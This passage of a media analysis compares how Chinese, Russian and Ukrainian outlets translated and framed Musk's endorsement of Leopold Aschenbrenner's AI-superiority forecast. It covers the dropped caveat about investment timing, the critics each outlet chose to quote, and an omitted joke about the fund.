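| СИА | 30 Nov | Musk: AI and robots will surpass humans in everything, but "the exact timing of investment decisions is of enormous importance" | RBC, Business Insider | Headline and text | No | Gerber, Freeman |
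| RuNews24 (headline and summary) | 30 Nov | Elon Musk: Robots and AI will overtake people: when to expect it and whether to be afraid | None | No | No | Unnamed sceptics |
| Phoenix | 30 Nov | "AI stock god's" 167-page letter sets off Silicon Valley, Musk steps in to comment | None for Musk's posts | Text | Yes | Baker, unnamed analysts |
| Vesti | 30 Nov | Elon Musk assessed the prospects for AI and robotics | X | Text | No | None |
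| Life.ru | 30 Nov | People will give way to machines: Elon Musk forecast AI's superiority in all spheres of activity | X | Text, in paraphrase | No | None |
| InternetUA | 30 Nov | Musk said that AI and robots will surpass people in all kinds of activity | NV, Business Insider | Text | No | Baker, Gerber, Majmudar, Golub |
| Charter97 | 1 Dec | Musk made a bold forecast about robots and AI | Business Insider | Text | No | Baker, Gerber, Majmudar, Golub |

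All six Russian and Ukrainian headlines name Musk, and none names Aschenbrenner. Only СИА's has the caveat.

Musk endorsed the forecast and had told Isaacson much the same in October, so presenting it as his own isn't false. But someone who writes "Leopold is right that this will happen, but timing matters" is usually conceding the first half to make the point in the second, and five of the six headlines leave out the point about timing. A person who saw only Life.ru's headline would think Musk had made a new prediction that weekend, when he had mostly repeated an old one and added a warning for investors.

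RuNews24 promises in its headline to tell readers when to expect these developments, although Musk gave no date. Charter97 opens by describing Musk as *certain* that machines will far surpass people at any task. He may well be certain, but he did not use that word.

The headlines also smooth out Musk's grammar. In the quotations, superintelligence and robots surpass human *activities*, but in most headlines they surpass *people*, in all spheres or in everything. He probably meant this, but readers can't tell from the headlines that his wording was less clear.

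None of this shows why editors chose these headlines. 新浪财经's newsflash has no separate headline, so the page uses its opening words as the title. The title breaks off in the middle of the Chinese word for "robots", well before Musk's caveat about timing, apparently because of a character limit. The caveat may therefore have been lost without anyone deciding to remove it. СИА included the caveat by writing a very long headline and shortening the quotation by a word.

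### Timing of decisions or timing for decisions

The translators agree fairly closely on Musk's prediction but not on the caveat.

| Report | The caveat, put literally into English |
|---|---|
| 新浪财经 | The exact timing of investment decisions is crucial |
| Phoenix, in paraphrase | The timing of investment is extremely important |
| СИА and Vesti, in quotation | The exact timing of making investment decisions is of enormous importance |
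| InternetUA and Charter97 | Exact timing is of enormous importance for making investment decisions |
| Life.ru, in paraphrase | The dates when technological changes arrive are of fundamental importance to investors |

СИА and Vesti print a version in which "timing" refers to when the decisions are made, which favours the reading that Musk was talking about trading. In InternetUA's version, an investor needs to know the timing *before* deciding. Musk doesn't specify there what the timing refers to, but the arrival of superintelligence is the natural guess.

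InternetUA's wording also steers readers towards the arrival reading. Just before the quotation, InternetUA relays Fortune's comment that Musk might doubt Aschenbrenner's dates, using the same Ukrainian word (терміни) for those dates as for "timing" in Musk's post. Charter97 does the same with the Russian word сроки. Since Charter97 writes in Russian but has the Ukrainian version of the caveat, the difference depends on which article each site copied, not on the language.

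Сроки is an awkward translation of "timing" in the trading sense. It normally means dates, deadlines or the period something takes, and a Russian official might use СИА's phrase for a committee's deadline for a decision. This may be why Фещук's own summary in Vesti takes the caveat to be about when the technology will arrive, which fits the word better. Life.ru then printed only that reading, without the quotation. If Life.ru worked from Vesti's article, the caveat changed from a comment about trading into one about technology within about an hour.

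None of these outlets prints Musk's English beside its translation, so readers can't check the translations against the original. 新浪财经 and СИА both attach the timing to the decisions, and they are very likely independent, since 新浪财经 published first and includes the sine wave that СИА lacks. The simplest explanation is that Musk wrote something like "the exact timing of investment decisions", and someone on the Ukrainian route rearranged it. This slightly strengthens the case that he was writing about trading, but the evidence is modest because Chinese translators often reorder sentences.

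### A forecast with the English attached

СИА and Charter97 both end with Musk's April 2024 forecast. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, quotes the original at length, so the two reports can be checked against it. Musk guessed that "the total amount of sort of sentient compute" in AI would probably exceed that of all humans in five years.

СИА wrote that AI may surpass all people taken together in ability, and Charter97 wrote that the capabilities of machines will probably exceed those of all people. Both sites keep the five-year timeframe and Musk's uncertainty, but omit "sentient compute", the strangest phrase in the sentence and the hardest to translate. The Russian and Ukrainian versions of the November post also omit the sine wave, perhaps for the same reason.

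Charter97 also reports that the forecast of AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 depended on there being enough electricity and hardware. Neither site reports how the forecast turned out, although СИА prints the deadline eleven months after it passed. Marcus complained in September that most of the media didn't know what to do about Musk's predictions. He has twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars against them, and says that Musk didn't respond either time.

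### Gerber, Freeman and the other reactions

СИА quotes two people who disliked the letter. One of them, Ross Gerber, who runs the investment firm Gerber Kawasaki, told Aschenbrenner to "stop publishing silly forecasts" and predicted that in three years people would no longer see updates about AI from Aschenbrenner.

That would be a poor test of which of them was right. Aschenbrenner might have stopped writing by November 2029 because his forecasts had failed and his investors had left, or because superintelligence had arrived in 2028, as he predicts, and a 167-page letter about it was no longer necessary.

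The analyst Brad Freeman called the letter a collection of absurd thoughts and predictions. He attached a meme from the cartoon *Scooby-Doo* that shows Aschenbrenner as a villain whose mask comes off to reveal Cathie Wood, the head of ARK Invest. Her firm's best-known fund buys shares in companies that she expects to transform the economy. That fund gained about 150% in 2020 and lost about 67% in 2022. Aschenbrenner's fund lost 67% in a single month.

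Freeman's comparison is fair on bold predictions and violent swings. The big difference is that Wood's fund didn't invest with borrowed money, so no lender could force it to sell at the bottom, and it later regained a good part of its losses. Now that Aschenbrenner has stopped borrowing, his fund is more like hers.

InternetUA and Charter97 leave out Freeman and mention Gerber only briefly, but they include objections from Majmudar and Golub, who disputed specific parts of the letter. A reader of СИА would therefore think that people had laughed at Aschenbrenner, while a reader of InternetUA would think that they had found gaps in his argument. Both selections probably came from the same Business Insider article.

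The two sites also simplify Gavin Baker's view. InternetUA reports that he thought the letter was strong, and Charter97 puts him on the favourable side under a subheading about the forecast splitting experts. Neither mentions his worry about competition between the labs, one of the more serious objections to the letter.

The critics were reacting to the letter, but some outlets make them seem to disagree with Musk. СИА summarises his post as "Aschenbrenner is right about superiority, but timing decides", and immediately adds that not everyone shares these assessments. In RuNews24's summary, Musk supports the forecast that machines will surpass people in every sphere, and sceptics call such predictions too bold. No outlet quotes any critic as denying that machines will eventually surpass people. On the arrival reading, Musk's own point would be close to Golub's complaint about deploying robots.

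### The missing joke

Of these outlets, only Phoenix reported that Musk had made fun of the fund a few hours before he agreed with its founder. In the other reports, his first response to the leak appears to be "Leopold is right".

Without the joke, Musk seems to admire Aschenbrenner more than he probably does. The agreement also loses some force, because conceding a point to someone he has just mocked means a little more than praising someone he already seems to like.

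The bigger effect is on how readers understand Musk's caveat. Phoenix reports that the fund lost 65%, that Musk joked about its lack of situational awareness and that he then wrote about investment timing, so its readers can easily connect the three. Vesti, Life.ru, СИА, InternetUA and Charter97 mention neither the joke nor the loss, and they leave out 2028, Aschenbrenner's date for superintelligence. The only date from the letter that appears in any of the five is the early 2030s, for robots mining gold on asteroids, so a reader could easily conclude that Musk's doubts were about asteroid mining.

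The articles don't explain why they omit the joke. Business Insider may have left it out, in which case the sites that relied on its article may never have seen it. The joke is also a pun on the fund's English name, which may have made it hard to translate. Phoenix had to tell its readers that Musk was playing with words. Someone who read only Life.ru's article would probably have guessed that Musk was impressed by Aschenbrenner's fund.
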